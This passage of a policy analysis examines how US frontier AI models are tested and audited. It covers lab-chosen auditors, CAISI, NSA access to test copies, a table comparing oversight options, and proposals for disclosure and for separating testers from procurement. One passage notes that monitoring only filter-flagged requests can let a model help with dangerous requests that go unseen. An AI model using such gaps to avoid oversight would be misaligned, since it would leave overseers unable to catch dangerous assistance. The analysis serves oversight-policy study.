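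So each company picks its own auditor. The quoted passages don't cover payment, but the company that hires an auditor normally pays for the audit. An auditor who expects to be rehired has a reason to avoid writing a report that would make the company switch auditors.

Listed companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit them, and that system works tolerably well, but those accountants apply rules someone else wrote, regulators inspect their work, and investors who lose money can sue. The AI auditors will check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" by the company. If a lab decides to monitor only the requests its filter has flagged, an auditor could truthfully report that the monitoring works even if the model helps with dangerous requests the filter misses. The auditors may also start a month before the minimum standards exist.

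The reports go to the board, and none of the commitments that Stan lists requires a company to show them to the government or the public. The commitments also don't specify how much access the auditor gets. A private firm might get the same unprotected versions that CAISI gets, or only a series of presentations. If the audits are meant to cover government versions on classified networks, the firm will also need staff with security clearances.

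Private auditors have one advantage over the NSA. They don't break into foreign networks, so they have little use for a model outside the audit, unless they also sell the Pentagon products based on the lab's models or advise it on what to buy.

The security agencies are involved anyway. The administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, set the accord's deadlines. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum calling the company a "hostile party". He now helps lead the group that follows up on Anthropic's safety promises. Nothing suggests that he has used the position against the company, but an arrangement designed to keep testing separate from procurement would be unlikely to give him that role.

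Some critics want to replace the accord with law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, and its text leaves room for later legislation.

Others would keep private auditors but change who chooses them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims rely entirely on companies' own tests or on vendors the companies selected. This overlooks CAISI and the British institute, but it fairly describes the audits under the accord. If the labs paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the auditors, no lab could reward an auditor for leniency. The labs would object that an auditor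 they didn't choose might leak their secrets, and the clearinghouse could have few auditors to assign because qualified firms are scarce.

Under the Great American AI Act, according to Transformer, CAISI would license and oversee auditors, and each frontier lab would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow its recommendations. A lab could still look for a lenient auditor among the license holders, but an auditor that approved everything could lose its license.

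### The options compared

| Option | Who pays | Who can overrule it | Deep access | Public results | Use in operations or buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in late 2026 | Congress | Commerce and the White House | Yes, if labs agree | Mostly stopped in June | Findings go to security agencies |
| Pentagon-sponsored research centers | The Pentagon | Federal agencies, including the NSA | Yes, if labs agree | Partner criteria, few results | Likely, unless barred |
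| Civilian tester with its own law | Congress | The president, within the law's limits | If the law requires it | If the law requires it | Only through agencies it shares with |
| Warner's bill | Mainly taxpayers | The NSA on tests, a board on standards | Yes, with weights | Some outside research | No bar, and agencies can pay for access |
| Auditors under the accord | Presumably the labs | The lab's management and board | Whatever the lab grants | Not required | Little, unless the auditor has military clients |

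A civilian testing body established by its own law rates best, but only if Congress gives it the right duties. As of July 2026, the bill furthest along would mainly write CAISI's existing work into law. Almost all the proposals are weak in the last column because most of them focus on who holds the model and include few details about what the holder may do with it. Congress or the president could set rules on use separately, and those rules would work under any of the five arrangements.

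### Cheaper rules

The easiest proposal to carry out would be to publish a short unclassified summary of each evaluation. It could give the version tested, how many days the testers had, whether the safeguards were on, the kinds of danger they looked for, and whether the lab had fixed what they found. None of that would help anyone build a weapon. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists more basic things the public still doesn't know about the testing framework, including which models it covers, who may see it, and whether labs may share covered models with foreign governments.

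The main objection to publishing summaries is the risk of leaks. If a summary showed that a model had passed the NSA's threshold, thieves would know which model to steal. The summary should therefore wait until the model's release, when the lab will usually be advertising its abilities anyway. Another problem is that officials who want to avoid trouble can write summaries with no useful information.

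Reports to Congress can include secret findings. The tester could give the full results to the intelligence committees and a shorter version to everyone else. The law should require a written report, because witnesses are easy to block. *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress* (Caputo, 2026) reported in November that agency staff now need White House approval to testify. A tester whose findings embarrassed the administration might never be allowed to appear. Members of Congress leak, though, and writing reports would take time that a center with CAISI's budget could have spent on tests. Requiring one report a year, plus an extra one when a tester finds something serious, would limit that time.

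The government could also publish its contracts with the labs, or at least the clauses on permitted uses, adjustable filters and oversight. Publication would quickly settle the dispute over whether OpenAI promised "minimal refusal rates." Instead, the government has been disclosing less. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. Protect Democracy sued for the testing framework, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the group's concern that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption. Publishing the rules and contracts would be the easiest way to address that concern.

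The Pentagon can object that disclosure would let an enemy learn what a model will refuse to do and plan around it. This is a good reason to redact a technical appendix, but a poor reason to hide a clause that says whether the government may monitor its own citizens. Labs would worry about competitors seeing their prices and special terms, but the government could withhold those.

A ban on using test access for operations would best address the worry about the NSA. The agency could keep test copies on separate computers, log every request, and delete the copies when the testing period ended. An inspector could compare the log with the list of planned tests. An analyst who wanted to use the model for spying would need a contract that allowed it, as the Pentagon's intelligence agencies already need for OpenAI's services.

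If the ban covered defensive work, officials would have to leave security holes in their own networks that they had the means to find. But an exemption for defensive work would let the agency search Microsoft's software for flaws, call the search defensive, and keep what it found. The rule could therefore require the government to report to the vendor any flaws it found with a test copy, though no rule could make analysts forget what the model was able to do. Reporting the flaws would close off some of the NSA's ways into foreign networks, but other users of the same model would probably find many of them within weeks anyway.

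Purchasing needs a less strict rule on sharing test results, because buyers should know if a model invents facts, and CAISI already has an agreement to help GSA with its evaluations. Problems arise when buyers learn how a model behaves without its safeguards and ask for that version, or hold the model's refusals against the lab. Testers could avoid both problems by telling buyers only about the version on sale, and only after its release. A warning might then come late for an agency that planned to deploy the model on release day, so serious faults would need an exception.

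Separating testers from other staff would support these proposals. Evaluators wouldn't attend negotiations or report to anyone who signs contracts, and they would wait a year before taking a job with a lab they had tested. CDAO would leave CAISI's taskforce or join only after a test was finished. Inside the NSA, the testers and the hackers would have different managers, though both would still work for the same director.

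Separating testing from purchasing requires more experts, and the government has few. If an agency has eight people who can analyze a language model in depth, two separate teams of four may both be too small to examine a new one in 30 days. A waiting period would also discourage researchers who plan to spend two years in government and then return to a lab. An agency without enough people for two teams could let the same specialists advise both sides, as long as nobody on the buying side decides their pay or promotion.
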